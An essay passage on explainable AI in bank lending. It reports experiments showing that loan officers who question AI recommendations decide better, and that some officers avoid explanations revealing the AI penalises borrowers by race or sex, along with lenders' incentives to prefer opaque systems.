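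Staff can still improve on a program if they question it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of just accepting them. This counts against the assumption that human involvement must reduce accuracy. But these officers were encouraged to question the AI, and a bank that rewards speed would discourage this.

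#### Lenders who would rather not know

Some decision-makers have reasons to avoid an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default. The loans were real and worth $10,000 each. The preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), describes a design in which participants approved one or both of two loans, and a random draw determined whether their pay depended on repayment.

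When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have earned the most. Those whose bonus depended on repayment wanted the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because a loan officer who never learns why the AI penalised a borrower can follow its advice without feeling guilty. Participants avoided explanations less when these appeared purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. This supports Chan's interpretation, since people who found explanations tedious would have skipped the financial ones too.

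In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations for a less blameworthy reason. They did not anticipate that the explanations would have helped them combine the AI's prediction with information only they had, and so make more accurate decisions. Similarly, an employee who knows about Ms Doyle's second job would benefit from learning whether the program had counted it, but might not think to look.

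Chan's results complicate the choice between systems, because the institution that makes the choice doesn't bear all the consequences. When a lender wrongly approves a loan, it is left with a bad debt. When it wrongly refuses one, it loses only the interest it would have earned, and it usually never learns of the mistake. It may therefore choose an opaque system partly because it would rather not know about such mistakes, and say that it chose the system for its accuracy. Rudin adds that companies selling predictions can lose their profits if a simple public model does the same job. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* argues that budgets and regulation also influence the decision.

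A bank that buys an explainable system may therefore find that nobody reads its explanations. It could show the reasons beside every prediction, so that staff don't have to ask for them. Hiding applicants' race and sex might make staff more comfortable reading the reasons, but the program could still penalise people through facts that correlate with both, and its explanations would then look purely financial.
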